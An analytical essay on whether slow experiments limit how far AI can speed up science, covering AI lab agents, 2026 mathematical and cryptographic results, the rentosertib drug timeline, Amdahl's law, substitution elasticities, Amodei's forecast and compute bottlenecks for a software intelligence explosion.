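Some worrying evidence comes from Ríos-García and colleagues, who examined more than 25,000 runs of AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs, and changed their beliefs after contrary evidence in only 26% of cases. Running more experiments doesn't help an agent that ignores the results. However, this is a weakness of the models tested, and a superintelligence would presumably not share it.

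Bisht and colleagues also say that current agents have no way to feed physical results back into the computational models behind their predictions. This is true of many systems, but the yeast system fit a new model to its own measurements and used it to choose another experiment. GPT-5 also used each round's results to design the next round, although it wasn't retrained on them.

Their claim that the successes have mostly been well-defined searches is better supported. Ginkgo's laboratory had to reduce a single number, the cost per gram, and the A-Lab worked from a list of target materials. Adam looked for genes to match known enzymes. In each case people had chosen the question and decided what would count as an answer. Robin had more freedom, since it chose which process in the eye to treat, but people chose the disease. None of these systems had to notice that the original question was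 the wrong one.

Other researchers also see a gap between the demonstrations and routine use. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI systems, but that the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to framing problems and judging results.

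Duraisamy thinks AI systems that run experiments will always need human judgement, because the results of experiments and simulations are often ambiguous. That seems too strong, since people find the same results ambiguous and a more capable machine might interpret them better. Bisht and colleagues think autonomous AI scientists are possible, but only with different training and a better way to keep track of what they believe during an investigation.

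Closed-loop laboratories could supply some of the missing knowledge, because they can record every failure. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a fairly simple program on old chemistry experiments, including unpublished failures that were available only because someone had kept the notebooks. When they used the program to choose conditions for making new crystals, 89% of the attempts worked, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists.

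## Has AI advanced faster in fields that need no experiments?

If experiments are the bottleneck in science, AI should have advanced fastest in the fields that don't need them. The record of 2026 roughly fits this prediction. A greater number of famous mathematical problems were solved in six months than in the previous three decades, while a drug aimed at a target that AI software had identified in 2019 was only starting its final trial. But mathematics and medicine differ in other ways too, and there has been little progress on some problems that need no laboratory.

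### Mathematics and code-breaking

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, then counted resolutions among the top 100. There were 32 in the six months to early December 2026. The record for a whole year had been four, and the total for 1992 to 2025 was below 32, or less than one a year. The recent rate is therefore at least 70 times the old average and 16 times the old record.

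Mentions measure a problem's fame better than its value. But an AI company can't improve its score on this list by choosing easy problems, a common weakness of AI announcements. djbinder found no evidence that AI mostly searches for counterexamples, where a single exception is enough to disprove a general rule. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

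Failed attempts take little time and money in mathematics, which may explain much of AI's speed there. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October, which cover 372 open problems. OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on fewer than one in ten. Drug developers fail about as often, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. But a typical result in OpenAI's release took three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000, whereas a failed drug can take ten years and many millions of dollars.

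The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros that matter of a certain function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single line. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. Less than seven weeks before Alpöge's announcement, one of the papers in OpenAI's release had ruled out zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

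The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, so verifying it did not require waiting for a biological process such as cell division. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians announced the next day that they had verified the steps with several proof-checkers.

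Cryptography is similar because a code is a mathematical object that its designers have fully defined. HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on it in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher working with the model wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

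Earlier researchers had proved that HAWK would be easier to break if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry, but they hadn't worked out whether its design contained one that could be found efficiently. The model found one, which reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to attack, but restoring the original security would have required doubling the size of the keys, and small keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

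The model did run tests, but on a computer, where a wrong idea wastes few resources. One copy of the model rejected the successful idea as infeasible before another copy made it work.

The same post includes a result that took longer to check than to find. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles a message in ten or more rounds, and cryptographers study weakened versions to learn how strong the full one is. In a week, the model found an attack on a seven-round version that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by making a key and seeing whether the attack recovers it, but the AES attack is still far too slow to run. People had to check it by working through the argument, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. So even a field that needs no laboratory can have a slow step, such as checking results,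 that faster discovery doesn't remove.

### One drug, almost eleven years

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

At the end of 2019, software from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine identified a protein called TNIK as a promising drug target. The software drew on papers, patents and measurements of scarred tissue, so it relied on experiments that other people had already done. A second program then designed a molecule to block the protein. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that it usually reaches a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months, against 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods, and that its chemists make and test only 60 to 200 molecules per project. Traditional projects often make thousands. If these figures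 are typical, the software has replaced many experiments as well as speeding up the thinking.

The drug, rentosertib, then had to go through human trials. AJMC, a medical news outlet, reports that the first safety tests were complete 30 months after the search for a target began. In the next trial, phase 2a, 71 patients in China took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. By the end, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air in one breath than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out an average of 20.3 millilitres less. The results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, are promising, but the groups were small.

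Phase 3 is the large trial that should show whether the drug works. Insilico Medicine announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had taken a dose, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The company's more detailed schedule is in Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. Combining it with the earlier dates gives this history:

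| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and the molecule | From 2019 | About 18 months |
| First safety tests in people | To about 2022 | About 12 months |
| Phase 2a trial | Results published in 2025 | 12 weeks of treatment for each patient |
| Recruiting patients for phase 3 | September 2026 to November 2028 (planned) | 26 months |
| Treating the last phase 3 patient | To November 2029 (planned) | 52 weeks |
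| Analysis, application and review | To September 2030 (planned) | About 10 months |

AI shortened the first stage. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that after that stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The whole process should take almost 11 years, and a traditional first stage would have added between one and two and a half years, so AI has saved roughly a tenth to a fifth of the total. Even a superintelligence that designed the molecule in an afternoon would have saved only another 18 months if the later stages took just as long.

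But some of the later steps could be faster. The plan is to recruit 320 patients over 26 months at about 50 hospitals, so each hospital will find one patient every four months on average. If all 320 started on the same day, the results could be ready about two years earlier. Only the 52 weeks of treatment depend on how fast lungs scar. About four years passed between the end of the safety tests and the first dose in phase 3, although each patient in the intervening trial took the drug for only 12 weeks. Much of the wait is for money, paperwork and patients, and better organisation might shorten it, as it might have shortened the delays caused by chemicals and faulty mixtures in GPT-5's protein experiments.

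Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico went straight from phase 2a to phase 3 in China, skipping the mid-sized trial that often comes between them. This has already saved some time, but it has little to do with AI. It is also risky, because the company is now testing the drug on 320 people for a year based on results from a few dozen people over three months.

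The comparison with mathematics is unfair in one way. The proofs of 2026 came from that year's AI models, while rentosertib came from the much weaker software of 2019. If today's models are designing far better drugs, the evidence won't appear in approval statistics until the 2030s. Kelly would expect this delay, but because of it, the record so far provides little evidence about how good current AI is at designing drugs.

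### A trial of the AI itself

A medical program that needs no laboratory may still need a clinical trial. Software can analyse a mammogram in seconds, but doctors need to know whether women are better off when it is used. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists with AI or to the standard reading by two radiologists without it. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

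These figures aren't enough to show how many cancers screening missed. Many of those are found only when a woman develops symptoms before her next appointment, which can be two years away, so the researchers had to wait. They eventually counted 82 such cancers in the AI group, 12% fewer than the 93 in the other group. With numbers this small, chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(82 + 93), or 13, so the gap of 11 could easily be luck.

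The trial was large enough for its main purpose, which was to show that AI was not substantially worse on this measure. But by a standard calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%. A more intelligent analyst could learn more from each scan, but couldn't make these cancers more common. The women in the trial were scanned in 2021 and 2022, so the software was at least three years old when the results were published in January 2026.

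### Are experiments the real cause?

Mathematics and medicine are extreme cases, and the difference between them could have several causes. One way to test whether the need for experiments explains it is to check whether all fields that need no experiments have sped up.

Discovery has not clearly sped up in every field that needs no experiments. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a review of public data up to August, compares three kinds of discovery that mostly happen on computers. Reports of security flaws in software rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had six in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. Mathematics had sped up somewhat, though the review came out before the autumn's results. Work on making algorithms more efficient showed no clear change on any of seven long-running measures.

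The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. No one has beaten the record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia since October 2023. People proved every improvement to the best known limit on how fast the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size, most recently in 2024.

None of these problems requires a laboratory, so experiments can't be the only thing that slows AI down. The review suggests other reasons. AI may be better at some tasks than others, and companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Money may matter too, since in April Anthropic announced up to $100 million of free use of its model for finding and fixing security flaws. After years of competition, there may also be little left to gain on some of these measures.

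A more important rival explanation is that computers can check answers automatically in some fields. A developer can give a model a million exercises in Lean, have a computer mark them, and train the model to do more of what worked, but nobody can mark a million drug designs overnight. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems for which a program can check any proposed solution, even though no solution was known when the set was made. On this view, AI is good at mathematics because it can practise on problems that a computer can mark, and whether a field needs laboratories has little to do with it.

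But this explanation overlaps with the objection from experiment, because in medicine the only reliable way to check an answer is often to run the experiment. Slow experiments would then hold AI back both while it learns to design drugs and when someone tests each design. The two explanations make different predictions only in fields where the check is physical but quick, or in fields with neither experiments nor an automatic check. The protein mixtures that GPT-5 designed for Ginkgo's robots are an example of the first, since a machine could score each one within about a day. Philosophy is an example of the second. If AI improves quickly at making proteins and slowly at philosophy, being able to check answers quickly matters more than whether a field needs experiments.

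Stockfish and the compression record count against checking as a complete explanation too, because a computer can score both automatically.

Regulation is a third possibility. In rentosertib's schedule, the official review takes only about six months of the four years from the first phase 3 dose to approval, though regulators are responsible for more of the delay because they also require the trial itself. Without them, Insilico could sell the drug sooner, but it would not find out any sooner whether the drug works. Doctors were in that position with hormone therapy until the 2002 trial. Yeast experiments are a fairer test of whether regulation explains the delay, because they need no approval from a drug agency. The robot scientist Adam still had to wait days for its yeast to grow.

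Physics might separate the causes better than medicine does, because theorists and experimenters study the same subject and neither group needs a drug regulator's permission:

- If experiments are the main limit, AI should speed up theoretical physics much more than experimental physics.
- If regulation is the main reason medicine is slow, both kinds of physics should speed up.
- If automatic checking matters most, theoretical physics should lag behind mathematics, because no program can yet check most physicists' arguments as thoroughly as Lean checks a proof.

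A count like djbinder's would be a good start, but it would have to separate solved equations from confirmed theories. Confirming a theory may require an instrument that hasn't been built yet, as it did for gravitational waves.

### More results and more progress

All of these comparisons count results, and a field can produce more results without making more progress. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). The number of scientific papers has grown enormously over the past century, but by several measures progress has been flat or has slowed. They conclude that producing papers was probably not what held science back. If so, using AI to produce papers faster would not remove whatever is slowing progress.

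They think it could even do harm. Reviewers have limited time, and errors in AI-based research spread easily. A tool that gets better predictions from an old theory may also delay the theory's replacement, much as astronomers before Copernicus could keep using an Earth-centred model by adding more circles to it.

Insilico's own figures fit well with the idea that human trials limit how fast new drugs advance. Of the 31 drug candidates the company has produced, 13 have permission for human trials and one has reached phase 3. Some of the others are too recent to have got that far. But if AI doubled the number of candidates tomorrow, the number of patients willing to join trials would stay the same.

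In mathematics, the argument is only partly right. The review of public data found that new papers posted online in combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging things, roughly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. That increase could easily be more output without more progress. The problems on djbinder's list are different, because mathematicians had wanted the answers for decades before any AI could supply them. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of those are now proved.

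AI's proofs can be hard for people to understand. Alpöge also tried to produce a proof that people could read, but according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but has no doubt that some uses would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI. If they did, the time human readers need might not slow mathematics down for long.

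Mathematics may also run short of good questions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in September that people are using up fruitful open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but nobody would learn anything from solving most of them. He compares this to a country short of drinking water although surrounded by an ocean.

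## How much can faster thinking speed up research that contains slow steps?

Rentosertib's developers saved only about a tenth to a fifth of the total time by designing the drug faster, because the trials still had to follow. The general rule is Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if some of its steps have to run one after another. If a job spends a share *p* of its time on steps that can run *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

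1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast.

Suppose a hypothetical drug project takes 12 years, with five years of design and seven of trials. If the design years consist entirely of thinking, which is a generous assumption, researchers who think ten times as fast finish the project in seven and a half years, or 1.6 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking saves only another six months, so faster thinking alone can make the project at most 1.7 times as fast. Halving the length of the trials as well reduces the total to three and a half years, which is 3.4 times as fast as the original project.

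But Amdahl's law, used this way, describes a single project. A company with a million AI researchers could start a thousand projects at once. Each drug would still take at least seven years, but a thousand might then arrive together. So a whole field can speed up by much more than 1.7 times if there are enough laboratories and patients for all the projects.

### What is a thousand times as much thinking worth?

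Economists have a formula for what happens when one input becomes plentiful and another stays scarce. Call the amount of thinking *T*, the amount of experimental work *E* and the rate of progress *Y*, and let each equal 1 today. If thinking and experiments have equal weight,

*Y*ʳ = ½*T*ʳ + ½*E*ʳ, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that spends its money well will use about σ% more thinking per experiment.

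When σ is below 1, *r* is negative, so *T*ʳ shrinks towards zero as thinking grows. If the amount of experimental work stays the same, progress can never exceed

2^(σ/(1 − σ))

times today's rate. When σ is exactly 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking. The results for other values are very different:

| Elasticity | Progress with 1,000 times as much thinking | Progress with unlimited thinking |
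|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | About 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | About 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | About 270 times | No limit |

Two people could agree about everything AI can do and still disagree completely about the singularity if one thinks the value is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 1.

Nobody has a good measurement of this elasticity for thinking and experiments in science generally, though economists have tried to estimate it for AI research, where most experiments are computer runs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for tasks across the US economy. The studies it cites measure how easily equipment and buildings replace workers, and their estimates range from about 0.3 to 0.7. In the formula above, that range gives a ceiling of 1.35 to 5 times today's rate. The paper also reports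 that the share of business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, despite enormous growth in computing power. An elasticity below 1 would produce this fall, because a very plentiful input becomes so cheap that people spend less on it in total. This is decent evidence about computers in offices and factories, but weak evidence about whether a cleverer biologist needs fewer experiments on mice.

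The number may also depend on how long people have to adapt. A biologist who can't run an experiment this month can do little to make up for it by thinking. Over ten years, she might invent a technique that makes the experiment unnecessary, or redesign her work so that one experiment replaces several.

The table also assumes that the amount of experimental work stays fixed. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, instead models a laboratory that has a fixed budget and can move money to whatever is holding it back. If thinking took half the budget and then becomes free, the laboratory can afford twice as many experiments. This doubles each of the finite ceilings, so at an elasticity of 0.5 progress could be four times as fast instead of twice as fast. But the extra money doesn't help if each experiment has to finish before the next can start.

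In this model, the effect of better AI depends on the share of research tasks it does, how good it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow down the whole process. If machines, including microscopes as well as AI, account for 20% of research spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by about 0.2%. As the machines get better at the same tasks, their share of spending falls, so each further improvement adds less.

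### Infinite intelligence, finite output

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies the same idea to the singularity. It considers an AI that improves itself until its ability at mental tasks becomes infinite in a finite time. If physical tasks are essential and the AI can't make them much more productive, economic output stays finite and may hardly grow afterwards. If the AI can keep finding ways to improve physical work, output can explode too. A critic can therefore accept Good's intelligence explosion and still deny that it leads to a technological explosion.

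Computers became about 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, yet economic growth didn't accelerate. This is a fair warning that faster thinking may not speed up research much, but arithmetic is a narrow task. A superintelligence would do all kinds of mental work, including designing better equipment for the physical work.

Aghion and colleagues also describe how good ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which would limit even a fully automated laboratory. A better mind would be better at finding the ideas that remain, but it wouldn't increase how many there are.

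### Amodei's forecast

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), tries to estimate how fast science would go given these limits. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and can order materials and direct laboratory equipment. Millions of copies run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

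He rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", by which he means how much a bit more intelligence helps with a given task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and he lists five things that could similarly limit a country of geniuses:

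- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and hardware take time, and many experiments have to wait for earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a very powerful AI to predict much further ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect them.
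- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

The first two limits are much the same as Kelly's objections about metabolism and colliders. Amodei adds that most of these limits loosen over time. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments could develop a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. It could also help build the bigger accelerator or design a quicker system of clinical trials. In the economists' terms, the elasticity starts low and rises, although the limits set by physical laws don't change.

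He forecasts that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He expects this to include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150. In a footnote he concedes that nobody may know by then whether lifespans have doubled, so this prediction could come true without anyone being able to confirm it for decades.

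The forecast rests on a claim about a small number of discoveries. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR, which edits genes, and optogenetics, which makes nerve cells fire when light shines on them. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for four reasons:

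1. The same few people make many of them, which suggests skill rather than luck.
2. Many could have come years earlier.
3. The successful projects were often small and poorly funded.
4. Most don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once.

A hundredfold increase seems much less likely to him. A century of progress in one year would require animal experiments and new instruments to work on the first attempt, and he thinks some experiments must be repeated a certain number of times to learn things that nobody can deduce. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, since much could happen in parallel.

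### How good are the reasons?

Edward Boyden, Feng Zhang, Karl Deisseroth and two colleagues published a 2005 paper that helped to found optogenetics. Deisseroth's laboratory later developed a way to make brains transparent, Boyden's found a way to enlarge tissue so that ordinary microscopes show more detail, and Zhang's was among the first to edit human genes with CRISPR. Their repeated success doesn't look like luck, but success also brings money, equipment and excellent students, so the first discovery may have led to some of the later ones. Another group reported editing human genes with CRISPR at the same time as Zhang's, so that step probably didn't require a genius.

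CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a discovery that could have come sooner. He says that people had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The history supports his argument less well than this suggests. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, but nobody knew what they were for. In 2003 Francisco Mojica, a Spanish microbiologist, found that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, which he could do only because others had by then sequenced enough viruses. An experiment published in 2007 confirmed that the sequences protect bacteria. After more experiments on how the system works, scientists had a version they could aim at a gene of their choice in 2012.

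So the delay between knowing that CRISPR was an immune system and using it as a tool was closer to five years than 25. Part of the 25-year delay supports Amodei's argument. Several journals rejected Mojica's paper, which didn't appear until 2005, and a sharper reader with the same databases might have spotted the match sooner. But a superintelligence in 1987 would still have needed the virus sequences to find it.

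The third reason is the weakest. People remember the small, neglected projects that succeeded and forget the thousands that failed, so a few famous successes don't show how much ingenuity matters. Amodei's list also includes genome sequencing, and the Human Genome Project was large and well funded.

The fourth matters most for the speed of the whole field, and it is plausible, since nobody needed optogenetics to invent mRNA vaccines. But working in parallel doesn't remove the initial wait. Suppose each discovery takes four years of laboratory work, and AI starts an unlimited number of projects on the first day. For four years, discoveries still arrive at the old rate of one a year. To reach 100 within ten years, 96 would have to arrive in the last six, or 16 a year. To reach 50 within five years, 46 would have to arrive in the fifth year. The slow end of Amodei's forecast is therefore much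 more plausible than the fast end, unless AI also makes each project much shorter.

The discoveries then have to become treatments. Regulators first approved a CRISPR therapy, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023, 11 years after the 2012 result. If medicines keep taking that long, a tool that AI invents in the third year will not lead to an approved treatment until the fourteenth.

### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

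Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. Better thinking could therefore shorten trials by producing more effective drugs, even if the biological processes themselves run no faster. This could save a lot of time for diseases where recruiting patients takes years.

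He cites the Covid vaccines, which he says took nine months to approve. Moderna's vaccine is a remarkable case of Amdahl's law. The company and its government partners settled on the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, so a superintelligence that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of more than eleven months. (The design was so quick partly because researchers had spent years experimenting on related viruses.)

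The vaccine worked so well that the trial's result was hardly in doubt. Of the 196 people who caught Covid in the main analysis, 185 had received the placebo. But researchers could count these infections within months because the virus was spreading quickly.

Amodei thinks approval should arguably have taken about two months. The trial's design would have made that very hard. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and researchers counted infections from two weeks after the second dose. A two-month schedule would have left only about two and a half weeks to see who fell ill, and no time for the earlier safety tests. Deliberately infecting volunteers could have produced an answer sooner, so the limit was partly a choice about acceptable risks.

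Amodei also allows about a year for testing a typical drug that works very well, with "a few tries" before researchers get it right. That seems possible for an infection. For slow diseases, it depends on finding an early sign that reliably predicts the later result, and the heart drugs of the 1980s show how badly such signs can mislead. Amodei recognises this problem for ageing, and says reliable early measures of ageing may be what researchers need most.

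### Why stop at geniuses?

Some critics think Amodei is too cautious. He imagines an AI that starts out somewhat smarter than the best scientists, but he hardly considers what would happen if it kept improving for ten years. The critics see no reason for progress to stop near the top of the human range. Scientific ability varies widely even among human brains, which run on about 20 watts, so a machine with far more power might be much more capable. A civilisation of such machines could put more thought into getting around a single slow experiment than humanity has put into any subject.

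Amodei writes in a footnote that he expects AI to build better AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because limits other than intelligence will matter more as intelligence grows. He later said in an interview that he doubted a godlike machine would be much better than 100 million geniuses at some problems in biology.

The footnote is a reasonable answer if the limits stay roughly the same, but he has already argued that intelligence loosens them. His critics take that argument further and think a smarter AI would build robots, or eventually molecular machines, that run experiments far faster than people can. Some laboratories could work much faster than they do now. Perfect equipment and organisation could have cut GPT-5's protein experiments from six months to about five days. But faster robots would make much less difference in a trial that treats each patient for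 a year.

Part of the disagreement is about society rather than science. Amodei writes that the pace he forecasts is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence, and that this is a reason to welcome a tamer future. His forecast is therefore partly about how fast people would allow change to happen. A critic who asks how fast a superintelligence could go if nobody held it back is asking a different question, and could give a much higher answer without contradicting him.

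### Is tenfold already too much?

Under the economists' formula, Amodei's tenfold speed-up is impossible at any elasticity below about 0.77, even with unlimited thinking, if thinking and experiments have equal weight and the amount of experimental work stays fixed. If the laboratory can spend the money it saves on more experiments, the minimum falls to about 0.70, the top of the range that Jones and Tonetti cite. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade requires the same tenfold speed-up. These results don't show that Amodei is wrong, because the cited estimates come from ordinary production and the equal weights are an assumption. If thinking made up 90% of the cost of research, an elasticity of 0.5 would be enough.

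His premise that more talented researchers would bring much faster progress is also open to doubt. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the American think tank EIG, points out that the share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth stayed weak. Economists disagree about why. One team found that ideas are getting harder to find. It estimates that improving computer chips at the same pace takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. Another team found that companies get at least as many ideas for their money as before, and that something else has slowed the growth of all firms. EIG suggests that new ideas may be spreading more slowly from the leading companies to the rest.

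On either account, ten times as many researchers would probably not make the economy grow ten times as fast. But this evidence is only indirectly relevant to Amodei's claim, because it covers every industry and counts ordinary inventors, while he asks what many more exceptional biologists could do. He also argues that medicine is unusually good at putting its discoveries to use.

Jones and Tonetti are far more cautious about the economy as a whole. If automation continues as it has in the past, they expect AI to raise incomes in 2060 only 13% above what constant growth would produce. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth can become explosive, but not until around 2060, and only if machines eventually take over every task. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that large gains require machines to do the vast majority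 of the tasks that hold production back. One such task, which people still have to do, is deciding which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds that he makes a strong case for modest effects over that period, even if AI itself improves very quickly.

Bayesian Investor disagrees in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the economists' fastest scenario. The forecasts differ mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen much sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the two camps differ largely over how seriously to take such bottlenecks.

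But the bottlenecks in these economic models are mostly tasks that only people can do. The AI Amodei describes could already choose its own hypotheses, and good enough robots could take over the bench work, though they would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

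## Does AI research itself depend on experiments?

An intelligence explosion could start entirely in software, without waiting for biological processes like cell division, but AI research is an experimental science too, as Kelly pointed out in 2017. Researchers usually can't tell from the code whether a change will improve a language model, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. This is an experiment in the ordinary sense, because someone intervenes and measures the result, though it uses computing power instead of cells and chemicals.

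Training runs are much easier to speed up than experiments on cells. Researchers can test an idea on a small model, try a thousand variations at once and copy the best one exactly. But results from small models don't always hold for large ones. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of "mixture of experts", a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. He illustrates the problem with invented numbers, in which the design is only 1.1 times as efficient as the usual one in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who tried it only at the small scale might well discard it.

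The largest training runs also take time, usually three to four months by outside estimates, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post. If each generation of AI needed one such run before it could help design the next, there would be only three or four generations a year, however fast the AIs could think. Better algorithms relax this limit, since a method that needs half the computation can train an equally good model in half the time. But if a company uses that saving to train a better model instead, the run takes as long as before.

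### Can AI researchers manage without more chips?

In an earlier essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson asks what would happen if AI took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same. He starts with the case against an explosion, which is that learning what works takes experiments, and experiments need computing power. Beyond some point, more AI researchers wouldn't help because there would be no spare chips to test their ideas on. Ideas also get harder to find, so progress would then slow down.

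The economists' formula for thinking and experiments makes this more precise, with computing power as the scarce input. Sceptics at Epoch AI, a research organisation, pointed to an elasticity of 0.7 measured in US manufacturing. With equal weights, that elasticity would limit progress to five or six times today's rate. The economic estimates that Davidson cites put the limit anywhere from about 2 to 100 times today's rate.

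He thinks these figures are too low for AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a washing machine factory would probably gain less from cleverer staff.

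Davidson's best reply is that the scarce input is experiments rather than computing power. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the computation, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Better thinking therefore increases the supply of experiments. This happens much less in biology, where researchers who understand yeast better still have to wait for it to grow.

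A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and those get bigger as the models do. Davidson replies that progress hasn't slowed, even though the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power. This isn't conclusive, because a single company could still have spent half its computing power on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of its biggest run, as a commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out. Davidson believes that companies' biggest runs did grow faster than their supply of chips, but says he isn't confident.

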